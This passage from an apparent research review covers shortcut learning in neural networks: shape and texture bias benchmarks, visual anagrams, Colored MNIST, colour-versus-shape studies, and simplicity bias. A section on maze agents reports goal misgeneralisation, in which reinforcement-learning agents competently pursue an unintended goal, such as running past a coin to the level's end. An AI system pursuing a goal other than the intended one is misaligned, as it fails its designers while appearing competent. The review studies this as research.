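A program made each shape image by isolating the object, blurring its surface and drawing the remaining contours in white on black. It made each texture image by cutting patches from inside the object, away from the outline, and rearranging them to avoid visible grid lines. The researchers then discarded images that did not show the intended cue clearly.

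The score uses the network's full ranking of categories, so a near miss counts for something:

sensitivity = (1/*N*) Σᵢ 1/*r*ᵢ

Here *N* is the number of images and *r*ᵢ is the position of the correct category in the ranking for image *i*. If a network ranks the correct category first, second and fourth for three shape images, its shape sensitivity is (1 + 1/2 + 1/4) / 3 = 0.58. If it ranks the correct category first, fifth and tenth for three texture images, its texture sensitivity is (1 + 1/5 + 1/10) / 3 = 0.43. Ordinary accuracy would be one in three for both sets of images. Texture preference is texture sensitivity divided by the sum of the two sensitivities, here 0.43 / (0.58 + 0.43), or about 0.43.

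Kim and colleagues had 66 raters judge the new images and 22 judge the old ones. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more than expected by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. Agreement on texture was 0.29 for the old images and 0.80 for the new ones. Agreement on shape was 0.73 for the old images and 0.98 for the new ones. The new images are clearly easier to recognise, but the tasks also differed. Raters named both cues in each old image but only one in each new image, and the categories for the new images were chosen for being distinctive.

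On the new benchmark, the paper gives ResNet-50 a texture preference of 0.49 (0.50 when calculated from the sensitivities in its appendix), compared with 0.77 on the cue-conflict images. The new figure means that the network recognised outlines of hourglasses and similar objects about as well as rearranged pieces of strawberry and similar surfaces. A network could be equally good at both and still follow the texture when the two conflict, so the new result contradicts the old one less directly than it seems to. The balance also depends on the choice of categories. With less distinctive ones, training methods designed to increase the use of shape no longer had statistically significant effects.

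Measuring shape and texture sensitivity separately can reveal differences that a ratio hides. Kim and colleagues tested ResNet-50s that had undergone adversarial training, which uses images slightly altered to mislead the network. One of the most strongly trained had a shape bias of 74% on the cue-conflict images, against 22% for the ordinary ResNet-50. On the new images, however, its shape sensitivity was only 0.43, compared with 0.56 for the ordinary network, and its texture sensitivity was also lower. Its high shape bias therefore did not reflect a greater ability to use shape, at least on these images.

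Kim and colleagues also criticise the suppression method, saying that it does not fully account for fine texture cues and still depends on ratios. The complaint about ratios seems weak, because Burgert and colleagues report a separate figure for each cue and divide only by accuracy on the unaltered images. Kim and colleagues also tested the method on networks whose training was meant to increase the use of shape. REFINED-BIAS showed the expected shift in these networks, but the suppression method did not. This favours REFINED-BIAS only if the training had the intended effect, which is part of what such a benchmark is supposed to test.

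### Visual anagrams

REFINED-BIAS and the suppression tests leave some doubt about global shape, because outlines contain local contours and shuffling creates unnatural images. Doshi and colleagues avoided both problems with visual anagrams, pairs of pictures made from the same 16 square pieces. One arrangement shows a wolf, for example, and the other shows an elephant.

They made the pairs with a diffusion model, an image generator that starts from random noise and removes it step by step. At each step, the model estimated how to change the image to look more like a wolf, and how to change the rearranged image to look more like an elephant. The program put the second estimate back into the original order and added it to the first, so the pieces gradually came to look like a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in the other.

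The test has 72 pairs from nine animal categories, and a model gets a point only if it recognises both pictures in a pair. Random guessing would get both right about once in 81 attempts. A model that ignored the arrangement would give the same answer to both pictures and score zero.

ResNet-50 recognised both pictures in 12 of 72 pairs (16.7%), while the best models approached human performance. Training made a large difference even between models with the same basic architecture and similar ImageNet accuracy. A vision transformer trained on labelled images scored 23.6%, while SigLIP, trained on images with captions, scored 77.8%. Training on stylised images, which greatly increases shape bias, had little or no effect on the anagram score. This suggests that the networks with high shape bias in 2018 had learned to disregard texture more than to use the arrangement of parts.

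Doshi and colleagues also compared the networks' internal activations for different pictures. In ResNet-50, two pictures made of the same pieces had more similar activations than two pictures of the same animal made of different pieces, even in the final layer. In one of the high-scoring transformers, the two pictures of the same animal had become the more similar pair by the later layers.

To see how such models use arrangement, the researchers limited the exchange of information between patches in DINOv2, a vision transformer trained on unlabelled images. The anagram score fell sharply when patches in the middle layers could draw only on others within one or two steps of them, but hardly changed when they could draw only on more distant patches.

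The anagrams are paintings of animals on a grey background, and this unfamiliar style may be part of why ResNet-50, which was trained on photographs, scores badly. But the style does not readily explain why the network responds so similarly to pictures made of the same pieces.

### Why ResNet-50 fails where BagNets succeed

The shuffling results seem to conflict with those from BagNets, which classify ImageNet photographs well from patches at most 33 pixels wide. The standard ResNet-50 mostly fails on the 6×6 shuffle, even though its squares are slightly larger than those patches and so should contain enough local evidence to identify many of the objects.

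The likely explanation is that a network may not learn to solve a task from small patches even when the task can be solved that way. A BagNet processes each patch separately, so training forces it to use evidence within patches. Late units in ResNet-50 can combine information from across the image, and may come to respond to an ear only when it is near an eye. Shuffling breaks up such combinations. Brendel and Bethge's masking experiment also supports this explanation, since ResNet-50 made more use than VGG-16 of the relationships between distant parts.

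Kim and colleagues measured a sensitivity of 0.80 to texture and 0.24 to shape for the 33-pixel BagNet, compared with about 0.57 and 0.56 for ResNet-50. Among the convolutional networks they compared, those whose units could draw on a larger area of the image tended to be more sensitive to shape and less to texture. On the anagrams, the three BagNets recognised between 1.4% and 5.5% of pairs, well below ResNet-50. So ResNet-50 uses more of the arrangement of image parts than a BagNet can, though far less than the best models do.

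The unnatural seams probably contribute to its failure too, since the grid lines alone did so much harm. BagNets did well on intact photographs but might also struggle with shuffled ones. In a 6×6 shuffle, only about one in 50 of the possible 33-pixel patches would lie entirely inside a square, and the others would cross a seam. BagNets are therefore a poor guide to what a standard ResNet-50 has learned.

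### Whether more shape bias brings robustness or accuracy

Geirhos and colleagues reported in 2018 that training on stylised images made networks more robust. This gain could have come from greater use of shape or from the extra variety of the images. Mummadi and colleagues separated the two explanations by also training networks on edge drawings, which remove texture without adding new styles.

Most of their experiments used a ResNet-18 and 20 ImageNet categories. Each network except the ordinary one trained first on altered images, and then on altered images and photographs together. All the networks classified about 87% of clean photographs correctly. The researchers measured accuracy on images with 15 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity, and counted how often each network answered by shape or by texture on 100 cue-conflict images.

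| Altered images used in training | Shape answers out of 100 | Texture answers out of 100 | Accuracy on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 39 | 64.7% |
| Edge drawings | 46 | 15 | 62.0% |
| Stylised photographs | 34 | 2 | 77.6% |
| Stylised edge drawings | 55 | 6 | 71.8% |
| Edge drawings, then stylised photographs | 62 | 5 | 71.6% |
| Stylised edge drawings blended with photographs | 22 | 13 | 79.0% |

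Mummadi and colleagues found that training on edge drawings quadrupled the number of shape answers but slightly reduced accuracy on corrupted images. The most robust network gave only 22 shape answers, and the one with the most shape answers was less robust than three of the others. Every network trained on stylised images was more robust than the two that were not. The researchers conclude that the variety of styles produced the robustness and that shape bias was a by-product. Styles taken from other ImageNet photographs worked nearly as well as styles taken from paintings. The researchers extended the findings to 200 categories and to deeper networks, including ResNet-50.

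This is stronger evidence than a correlation across existing models, because the researchers changed the training images. It shows that raising shape bias, as the cue-conflict test measures it, is not enough to make a network robust. Better use of global shape, which that test measures poorly, could still help.

Evidence conflicts on whether networks with more shape bias are more accurate on ordinary ImageNet photographs. According to Kim and colleagues, *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (Gavrikov and Keuper, 2024) found that, among networks with the same architecture but different training, a stronger texture preference goes with higher accuracy. Kim and colleagues found the same pattern when they ran the cue-conflict test on 32 versions of ResNet-50. But when they compared different architectures with similar training, the networks with more shape bias were more accurate.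 Burgert and colleagues cite Gavrikov and Keuper for the broader conclusion that neither bias reliably predicts how well a network generalises.

Measuring with REFINED-BIAS removed the contradiction, as a stronger shape preference went with higher accuracy in both comparisons. Among the 32 ResNet-50s, greater sensitivity to either cue also went with higher accuracy. But these networks differed in other ways too, including their training. The eight trained on blended or partly masked photographs were among the most accurate and the most sensitive to both cues, and most of them had trained for 600 or 800 passes through the data. Longer and more varied training could have improved both accuracy and sensitivity without either improvement causing the other.

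Doshi and colleagues found that, across 86 models, robustness to noise correlated more strongly with anagram scores (0.81) than with shape bias (0.62). The difference was larger for a test of whether models classify by the object or by its background (0.76 and 0.32). The models also differ in size, architecture and training data, any of which could improve both anagram scores and performance on these tests. Stylised training made Mummadi and colleagues' networks much more robust, but it barely changed the anagram score in Doshi and colleagues' comparison. Better use of global shape is therefore unlikely to explain the robustness gained from stylised training.

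## Colour against shape in classifiers and in maze agents

Most of the texture experiments tested networks trained on photographs, where researchers don't control how well each cue predicts the label. With artificial images, they can draw any shape in any colour and choose how often each matches the label. Networks relied more on colour in some of these experiments and more on shape in others, and much of the disagreement comes from differences in training setup.

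### Colored MNIST

MNIST is a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. Arjovsky and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, turned it into a test of shortcut learning, Colored MNIST, in which a network only has to say whether a digit is low (0–4) or high (5–9). A program prepares each image in three steps:

1. It gives the image a provisional label, 0 for a low digit and 1 for a high one.
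2. It reverses this label in a random 25% of the images, which gives the final label.
3. It colours the digit green for a final label of 0 and red for 1, but swaps the colours in some images: 20% of them in one training set, 10% in the other and 90% in the test set.

The two training sets are the same size, with 30,000 images each according to *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020). Across both, colour therefore matches the label in 85% of images and the digit matches it in 75%. When colour and digit point to the same label, that label is correct with probability

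(0.85 × 0.75) / (0.85 × 0.75 + 0.15 × 0.25) = 94%.

When colour and digit disagree, colour is right 65% of the time, so the most accurate rule for the training data is to go by colour every time and ignore the digit. This rule scores 85% in training but only 10% on the test set. A rule based only on the digit would score 75% on both. *Fishr* (2021), a paper on a later training method, gives the same test accuracy for an ideal model. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that an algorithm that only minimises training error will tend to rely on colour and then fail when the relationship between colour and label reverses.

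Colored MNIST shows how much damage a shortcut can do, but it is a poor test of whether networks prefer colour, because colour predicts the training labels better than shape does. Colour is also a much simpler cue, since the network only has to tell two colours apart, while the digits 0 to 4 have no common shape that distinguishes them from 5 to 9.

*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) reports a swapped version in which colour is the stable cue and the digit is the unreliable one. The two versions are statistically the same problem, but the training method that Arjovsky and colleagues had proposed for making networks rely on stable cues failed more visibly in the swapped version. The network evidently processes colours and digits differently even when they carry the same information.

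### Cues that predict the label equally well

In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) made every cue a perfect predictor to see which one a network would use. They based their design on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which measures how well people switch between rules for sorting cards.

Suppose class 1 contains small red squares, class 2 medium green ellipses and class 3 large blue triangles. Size, colour and shape always change together in the training images, so a network can classify them perfectly using any one of the three. The test images include every combination. If the network puts a small green triangle in class 1, it is relying on size. Class 2 would indicate colour, and class 3 shape.

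Each network received a separate score for each cue, equal to the percentage of its answers that matched that cue. With three classes, a network that uses only colour scores 100% for colour and 33.3% for every other cue, because each of the others agrees with colour in a third of all combinations.

The researchers' main dataset was dSprites, which shows simple shapes on a black background. They added four colours to it, giving almost three million images, each 64 pixels wide. The competing cues were colour, size, shape and orientation, while position varied at random. They trained a fully connected network, a small convolutional network (ResNet-20) and a vision transformer ten times each, with different random starting weights.

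All three kinds of network scored close to 100% for colour. The fully connected network and the transformer were at chance on the other cues. ResNet-20 also made some use of size, then shape, then orientation. When colour no longer predicted the label, size became the dominant cue and the order of the rest stayed the same.

When trained on 33,488 photographs of faces, the networks relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age, though no cue dominated as colour had. The researchers link the reliance on ethnicity to skin colour. The networks classified new faces perfectly when all three cues agreed, but none of the three fully accounted for this, so the networks may also have used an unlabelled cue.

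The order hardly changed with the architecture or the starting weights, which suggests that it comes largely from the cues. But these images make colour very easy to use. Each object has a single flat colour, so a network can get the colour from any pixel of the object. To identify the shape, it has to compare many pixels, and the object can be anywhere in the image.

### How much room each solution takes up

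Scimeca and colleagues looked for an explanation in the space of all possible weights, where each point is one setting of a network's weights. Many different points fit the training data perfectly, some by using colour and others by using orientation. If the colour solutions fill more of the space, training may be more likely to end at one of them.

Ordinary training almost always produced a colour solution. To get a solution for another cue, the researchers trained ResNet-20 on every combination of properties and labelled the images by that cue alone. They then examined the surroundings of each solution in three ways, using the original training data, in which all the cues agree:

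- They plotted how the loss rises when the weights move away from the solution in two random directions. The surface was wide and flat around colour solutions and narrower and steeper around orientation solutions.
- They shifted the weights by a random amount, trained the network again for 50 passes through the data and checked which cue it now used. Networks that started from a colour solution returned to colour even after large shifts. Those that started from other solutions drifted towards colour as the shifts grew. By this measure, colour had the largest region around it, followed by shape, size and orientation.
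- They looked for curves that connect two solutions and keep the loss near zero all the way. Somewhere along such a curve, the network has to switch cues. Between colour and orientation, it went by colour until close to the orientation end.

The researchers attribute this to simple rules taking up more of the parameter space. To measure how simple each cue is, they trained ResNet-20 networks of different widths and recorded how many weights a network needed to get its training error below 1%.

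| Cue | Weights needed |
|---|---|
| Colour | 1,200 |
| Size | 4,600 |
| Shape | 17,600 |
| Orientation | More than 273,000 |

They use these counts as a stand-in for Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given result, which no algorithm can compute in general. Earlier theoretical work by Valle-Pérez and colleagues connects this complexity with the probability that a network with random weights computes a function *f*:

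P(*f*) ≲ 2^(−*a*K(*f*) + *b*)

Here K(*f*) is an estimate of the function's complexity, and *a* and *b* are constants that do not depend on *f*. If *a* is 1, a function that takes ten more bits to describe has a limit about 1,000 times lower. Complex functions must therefore be rare, although the inequality does not guarantee that any particular simple function is common.

Ranking the cues by the number of weights needed gives the same order as ranking them by how much ResNet-20 used them. This is suggestive, but four cues would match by chance one time in 24. The regions around the solutions fit less well, because the region for shape was larger than the one for size, although the network used size more. The curves are weaker evidence still, because a single line between two points reveals little about volume in a space with so many dimensions. The theory also concerns random weights, and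 gradient descent does not pick its solutions at random.

### Networks that went by shape

A year before the texture finding, Ritter, Barrett and colleagues (2017) reported in *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks* that ImageNet networks preferred shape to colour. They adapted a test that psychologists use with children. Each trial used pictures of an object, a second object with the same shape but a different colour, and a third with the same colour but a different shape. One trial used a silver tuning fork, a black tuning fork and a silver guitar capo (a clamp for the strings). They compared the activations in the last layer of Inception, a convolutional network, to see which of the other two objects was closer to the first.

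The shape match was closer in 68% of trials with objects from child studies and 97% of trials with pictures from an image search. The trials tested shape against colour, not texture, so these percentages can't be compared with scores on the cue-conflict test.

The researchers also trained 15 Inception networks that differed only in their random starting weights. On the objects from child studies, the networks chose shape 45% of the time on average at the start of training and 63% at the end. The standard deviation at the end was about five percentage points, although the networks had almost identical accuracy on ImageNet. Ritter and colleagues consider this variation large. It amounts to two or three trials in a test of 50, which used only ten sets of objects, each on five backgrounds.

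These results are compatible with the finding that networks favour colour over shape when both cues are perfect predictors. In ImageNet, objects in the same category, such as cars, often differ in colour, so classifying by colour would cause many errors. Ritter and colleagues attribute the preference for shape partly to how natural images are labelled in ImageNet. That preference also fits Burgert and colleagues' finding that ResNet-50 loses little accuracy on greyscale images.

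In *Learning Inductive Biases with Simple Neural Networks*, Feinman and Lake (2018) trained a small convolutional network to name coloured polygons. The name depended only on the shape, and the colours and textures were random, so colour carried no information about the name.

The test showed the network a new object and three others, one matching it in shape, one in colour and one in texture. Before training, the network's activations were closest to the shape match in 38% of trials, the colour match in 42% and the texture match in 20%. After training on six examples of each of eight shapes, the network chose the shape match in 75% of trials.

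Feinman and Lake then reversed the task, so that names depended on colour. After only six training images, three for each of two colours, the network chose the colour match in 73% of trials. The shape experiment used 48 images. Their explanation is that the network can identify a colour from a single pixel, while recognising a shape is much harder. Colour was therefore the easier cue to learn in these images too. The network in the main experiment relied on shape because colour was no help in naming the objects.

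In the same study, the network's choices depended on how Feinman and Lake drew the images. They stored texture separately from the red, green and blue values. When they instead drew the texture over the colours, as in an ordinary picture, the network chose by shape even before training.

### Agents that learn from reward

In reinforcement learning, a network called an agent learns to choose actions instead of labels. It receives an observation, such as an image of a maze, and chooses an action, such as a step to the left. The designer assigns a numerical reward to certain outcomes, and training makes actions that lead to more reward more probable. The agents in the experiments below learned with proximal policy optimisation, a common algorithm that uses gradients to adjust the weights, as classifier training does.

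In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) studied *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent stays competent in new conditions but pursues the wrong goal. In one experiment, they trained an agent to reach a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a video game level. When they put the coin somewhere else, the agent still avoided the obstacles but usually ran past the coin to the end of the level, because going there had worked just as well in training. Placing the coin at random in only 2% of the training levels made the agent much more likely to go for it.

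Langosco and colleagues distinguish goal misgeneralisation from aimless behaviour by comparing two explanations for an agent's sequence of states and actions, τ, in new conditions. *p*_agent(τ) is the probability of that sequence if the system is pursuing some reward, averaged over the rewards it might be pursuing, and *p*_device(τ) is the probability if it is following a fixed set of responses without a goal. Goal misgeneralisation occurs if the agent receives little of the intended reward and *p*_agent(τ) is on average larger than *p*_device(τ).

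One of their experiments set colour against shape. The agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line at a random place in a maze. The researchers then gave it mazes with a yellow gem and a red line instead. The agent went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials, not counting those where it had to pass through the red line to reach the gem.

The training data fit both "go to yellow things" and "go to lines". According to Langosco and colleagues, choosing the gem is goal misgeneralisation if the agent was supposed to collect lines.

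### What the maze agents could see

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, repeated the experiment and found that the agent often could not see the objects. The game draws a picture 512 pixels wide, then shrinks it to 64 pixels for the agent. In the largest mazes, this makes each square two or three pixels wide. In a sample of 100 levels, the shrinking removed the line completely about half the time and the gem about a fifth of the time. When an object remained, it was one to four coloured pixels, which leaves little shape to recognise.

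Suppose an agent has no preference, heads for whichever object it can see, and chooses at random if it can see both or neither. If the shrinking hides the two objects independently, a rough calculation gives this agent reaching the gem first in about 65% of levels. The hidden lines therefore probably do not account for the whole 89%, but they make that figure much weaker evidence of a preference for colour.

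Ramanauskas and Şimşek built a simpler maze in which both objects are always visible and have exactly the same colours. Training an agent in it took about 40 minutes instead of 40 hours, so they could train more than 1,000. They first trained 100 agents to find a yellow line. The agents differed only in the random seed, the number that determines their starting weights and the mazes they train on. Most again preferred the yellow gem to a red line. But when the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many agents chose the line, while others still chose the gem.

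Their explanation starts from how a computer stores colour. Each pixel has three numbers, for red, green and blue, and the agent receives them as three separate pictures, or channels. Yellow is red and green together, with no blue. On a black background, the objects therefore appear as follows:

| Object | Red channel | Green channel | Blue channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (training) | Visible | Visible | Invisible |
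| Yellow gem | Visible | Visible | Invisible |
| Red line | Visible | Invisible | Invisible |
| Green line | Invisible | Visible | Invisible |

The yellow line looks the same in the red and green channels, so an agent can learn to find it from either one. Training favours neither channel, and which one the agent learns to use can depend on the random seed.

Suppose an agent has learned to use only the green channel. In a maze with a red line and a yellow gem, it can see only the gem, so it goes there. An observer might conclude that the agent prefers colour to shape. In a maze with a green line and a yellow gem, it sees both objects as equally bright. To the agent, they differ only in shape, and the line looks exactly like the training object. If it goes to the line, the observer might conclude that it prefers shape to colour, even though it has followed the same rule both times. An agent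 that uses only the red channel would do the opposite, going to the line when the line is red and to the gem when the line is green.

If this explanation is right, an agent that prefers green lines to red ones should also prefer a yellow gem to a red line. The researchers tested this on 100 agents trained with black backgrounds. Given a choice between a red and a green line, the agents split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference. An agent's choice between the two lines accounted for 56% of the variation in its choice between the yellow gem and the red line (R² = 0.56).

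That supports the explanation but leaves much of the variation unexplained. Ramanauskas and Şimşek had expected a closer relationship. They also inferred the agents' use of channels from behaviour and did not examine the networks' activations. The explanation does not explain why most agents in the earlier mazes chose the gem over the red line, while their choices between the gem and the green line were more mixed. They suspect the cause is the patterned backgrounds, whose colours are not spread evenly over the three channels. With black backgrounds, the results for red and green lines were much more alike.

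In a further experiment, the researchers trained 100 agents to find a red line on a black background. The line is visible only in the red channel, where a yellow line looks identical, so the researchers expected the agents to prefer a yellow line to a red gem. About half pursued the gem instead, and the researchers do not know why.

They also trained 512 agents to find a white line, which is visible in all three channels. Only one highly capable agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. If colour generally mattered more to such agents than shape, this preference should have been common.

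### Agents that went by shape

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested many more objects. They combined four shapes (crosses, diamonds, pluses and rings) with three colours (black, red and blue) to make 12 objects. None of these colours is a mixture like yellow, and each object is drawn in a 16-by-16-pixel square, so the agent can see its shape.

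Brown and Young trained one agent to find each of the 12 objects. They then copied these agents and trained the copies further on a second object, which was red or black. This produced 96 more agents, for a total of 108. To measure preferences, they put pairs of objects in a maze and recorded which one the agent reached first. They included a new colour, green, and two new shapes, which made 24 objects and 276 pairs. Each agent had 100 trials with each pair.

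An agent could in principle choose the cross over the ring, the ring over the diamond and the diamond over the cross. To test whether the preferences were more coherent than that, Brown and Young borrowed the Elo system for rating chess players. It gives each object a score *V*, from which it predicts how often the agent will choose object A over object B:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(*V*_A − *V*_B)/400))

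A lead of 200 points, for example, means that the agent should choose A in 76% of trials. Using scores calculated from three quarters of the pairs, the researchers correctly predicted which object agents would choose more often in 89.7% of cases among the remaining pairs. This figure excludes near-ties and covers almost 300 agents, because it includes others that trained with a second, unrewarded object in the maze. The agents never had to choose between two rewarded objects during training, so their training did not guarantee such consistency.

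Shape influenced the agents' choices more than colour on average, but there were exceptions. The agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, while the one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects to diamonds. Brown and Young also fitted a mathematical model to all the agents' choices. It gives each colour and shape a strength, which indicates how quickly an agent comes to value that property when trained on an object that has it.

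| Property | Strength in the model |
|---|---|
| Cross | 8.9 |
| Ring | 6.1 |
| Plus | 6.1 |
| Blue | 4.8 |
| Red | 4.5 |
| Diamond | 3.5 |
| Black | 1.6 |

Diamonds come below red and blue in this list, which fits the behaviour of the agent trained on a red diamond. Black was probably weak because the maze walls were also black, so the colour did little to set the object apart from them.

The order of training also mattered. Agents often continued to value the colour or shape of their first object after training on a second one that had neither. If the two objects shared a property, the second round of training strengthened the agent's preference for that property and left it with little preference for the new one. An agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross valued crosses much less than one trained only on a red cross, probably because it already went to red objects and could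 reach the red cross without learning anything about crosses. Brown and Young compare this with gradient starvation, in which one cue loses its training signal because the network already succeeds by using another. When the two objects had nothing in common, the order made little difference.

Brown and Young trained each agent with only one random seed, although Ramanauskas and Şimşek had shown that the seed can reverse a preference. Comparing two individual agents, such as those trained on the red cross and the red diamond, therefore gives weak evidence. The averages are more reliable, but among the agents trained on a single object, there were only three for each shape and four for each colour.

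### Why the winner changes

Brown and Young present their result as agreeing with the studies by Ritter and colleagues and by Feinman and Lake, but the agreement is looser than it seems because the training differed. Colour was useless in Feinman and Lake's training and probably unreliable in ImageNet, so training would push a network to ignore it. Training only on red crosses does not push an agent to ignore colour, because colour and shape predict the reward equally well.

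The more serious conflict is with Scimeca and colleagues, who also made colour and shape equally reliable but found that their classifiers relied mostly on colour. One difference is that those classifiers had to tell three kinds of object apart, while a maze agent trained with a single object only has to find it, and can use anything that makes it stand out from the walls and floor. A cross may stand out well because of its distinctive edges, whatever its colour.

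Shapes also vary more in dSprites, where the object can be in any of 1,024 positions and appears at a range of angles. In Brown and Young's mazes, a cross is always the same 16-pixel pattern, upright and aligned with a square of the grid. A few filters could learn to respond to that pattern, which would make shape a much easier cue than it is in dSprites. Neither study tested this explanation, but a researcher could by rotating and resizing the objects in the maze.

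Testing one colour against one shape reveals little about colour and shape in general, because neither is a single cue for a network. A red line and a yellow gem look different in colour to people, but they are equally bright in the red channel. In the mazes, black was a far weaker cue than red because of what surrounded it, and the agents learned to value crosses much more readily than diamonds.

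The experiments therefore support a preference for colour over shape only in images of objects in one flat colour on a plain background. In such images, networks need fewer weights and fewer examples to learn colour than to learn shape, and classifiers tend to use colour when both predict the label perfectly. Photographs meet these conditions less often, because lighting changes an object's colour and members of the same category may differ in colour. But networks trained on photographs also rely on colour when it carries information about the label, as in Burgert and colleagues' images of skin lesions and stained blood cells.

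## What makes a cue easy to learn

Scimeca and colleagues' classifiers relied on colour even though shape predicted the label just as well, so reliability cannot explain this reliance on colour. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) therefore separate two properties of a cue in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*. *Predictivity* is how reliably the cue indicates the label in the training data. *Availability* is how easily a network can extract the cue from the input, whatever its predictivity. In an extreme example from *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity* (Fel, Béthune and colleagues, 2024), encrypting an image preserves all its information but makes that information much harder to extract.

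### Varying predictivity and availability separately

Hermann and colleagues generated artificial data in which they could set both properties for two cues, a shortcut cue (1) and an intended cue (2). A program makes each example in three steps:

1. It picks a label *y*, either −1 or +1.
2. For each cue, it draws a number *z* from a bell curve with its centre at *y*μ and a standard deviation of 1. The sign of *z* is the label that the cue indicates. With μ = 1.28 the sign is right in 90% of examples, and with μ = 1.04 in 85%.
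3. It multiplies each *z* by an amplification α and a fixed random direction *w*, which is a list of 100 numbers. The input is the sum, *x* = α₁*z*₁*w*₁ + α₂*z*₂*w*₂.

Amplification makes a cue a larger part of the input without making it more predictive. It can represent a wider range of values, like stronger contrast in an image, or repeated copies, like an object that covers more pixels. The researchers also varied a cue's availability by passing it through several nonlinear layers of a random network before adding it to the input, so a trained network had to undo those layers to recover it.

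Even an ideal classifier would make some use of a predictive shortcut cue, so using it is not in itself a bias. Hermann and colleagues therefore compared each network with the statistically optimal classifier for the same data. They tested both on 900 combinations of cue values and measured how closely the decisions followed each cue, from 0 for no relation to 1 for a perfect match. Reliance is the value for the shortcut cue minus the value for the intended one, and

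shortcut bias = reliance of the network − reliance of the optimal classifier

Suppose the cues are equally predictive, so the optimal classifier has a reliance of 0, and a network agrees with the shortcut cue on 90% of the inputs and with the intended cue on 60%. On a scale where 50% agreement is 0 and 100% is 1, these rates are 0.8 and 0.2, which gives a shortcut bias of 0.6.

When both cues were right 90% of the time, networks preferred the more amplified one. With the shortcut cue amplified 64 times as much as the intended one, they were biased towards it even when it was right only 85% of the time. The bias grew with the number of layers and was larger in networks with a nonlinear step, such as ReLU (which replaces negative values with zero), than in purely linear ones. Networks also preferred a cue presented directly to one first passed through several random layers.

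The effect of size also appeared in simple images. Each image showed a circle and a square, and the colour of each object was one of the two cues. A ResNet-18 relied more on the larger object. When the circle covered four times as many pixels as the square, the network was biased towards the circle even if the circle's colour was the less predictive cue.

### Backgrounds in natural images

Hermann and colleagues then trained ResNet-18s on versions of Waterbirds in which the bird was 99% predictive of the label and the background's predictivity varied. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on birds against the wrong background fell much further than it would have for an optimal classifier. The result was similar for photographs of celebrities when the label was "attractive" and the shortcut cue was a smile. An optimal classifier can identify both cues from the start, while the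 network had to learn to recognise birds from 1,200 photographs. In this experiment, availability therefore includes how much data a network needs to learn a cue.

When the researchers next shrank the background, blanked out part of it, or made it grey, noisy or blurred, networks relied more on the bird. These changes also affected networks already trained on ImageNet. Shrinking the background meant enlarging the bird, which also makes the bird easier to see, but removing the background's colour left the bird unchanged.

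### Why a ReLU network is biased and a linear one is not

Hermann and colleagues' theory covers networks with one hidden layer so wide that training amounts to fitting the data with a fixed kernel. The kernel is a function that measures how strongly a training step on one input changes the network's output on another. For a linear network, it is the inner product of the two inputs, which is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates. For a ReLU network, it also depends nonlinearly on the angle between them.

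The network builds its predictions from the kernel's eigenfunctions, which are basic patterns of output. If the examples of each class lie close together, only one of these patterns matters for the linear kernel. In the researchers' approximation, two matter for the ReLU kernel, one that changes sign when the input does and one that does not.

To measure bias, the researchers rescaled one cue and calculated how much the predictions changed in form, ignoring their overall size. A linear network has only one pattern, so its predictions can grow or shrink but cannot change in form. In a ReLU network, rescaling alters the mix of the two patterns. The network is then more sensitive to the first cue whenever

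α₁²μ₁² − α₂²μ₂² > 0

When two cues are equally predictive, the network always relies more on the more amplified one. If a shortcut cue is right 85% of the time and the intended cue 90%, the network relies more on the shortcut once its amplification is more than 1.28 / 1.04 = 1.23 times that of the intended cue.

The linear network's function has no bias only in the sense that rescaling a cue leaves the function's form unchanged. Writing the network's single pattern in terms of the two cues gives each a weight of α²μ, so when two equally predictive cues disagree, the function would tend to follow the more amplified one. A likelier reason the linear networks in the experiments showed little bias is that a linear model can cancel any amplification by giving the cue a smaller weight.

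Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, also question the assumption that examples in the same group lie close together, because real images within a group vary a great deal. In their analysis, this spread makes even linear networks give more weight to the cues of larger groups. Shortcut learning therefore does not require a nonlinear network, although this preference comes from the number of examples rather than from amplification.

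### Slab cues and the randomisation test

A cue can also be hard to use because the rule that connects it to the label is complicated. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built datasets in which each cue is a single number and the arrangement of the classes along the number line sets its difficulty:

| Cue | Classes from left to right | Cuts needed to separate them |
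|---|---|---|
| Linear | A, B | 1 |
| Five-slab | A, B, A, B, A | 4 |
| Seven-slab | A, B, A, B, A, B, A | 6 |

With a linear cue, all examples of one class lie to the left of zero and all examples of the other lie to the right. With a five-slab cue, the examples fall into five bands that alternate between the classes. Shah and colleagues define the simplicity of a cue as the smallest number of linear pieces in a decision boundary that gets the best possible accuracy from that cue alone.

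One dataset had a linear cue and 49 five-slab cues, and each of the 50 was enough to classify every example correctly. To find out which ones a trained network used, the researchers randomly shuffled a cue's values among the test examples and then measured the AUC, a score that is 1 if the network ranks every positive example above every negative one and 0.5 if its ranking is no better than chance.

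Scrambling the linear cue reduced the AUC to 0.5, while scrambling all the five-slab cues at once left it at 1.0 and hardly changed the network's raw outputs. The result was the same for fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks. It held even when a fully connected network had 249 complex cues and only one simple one. Networks trained on data without the simple cue learned the complex cues and reached 100% accuracy, so a lack of capacity or examples was not why the other networks had not used those cues.

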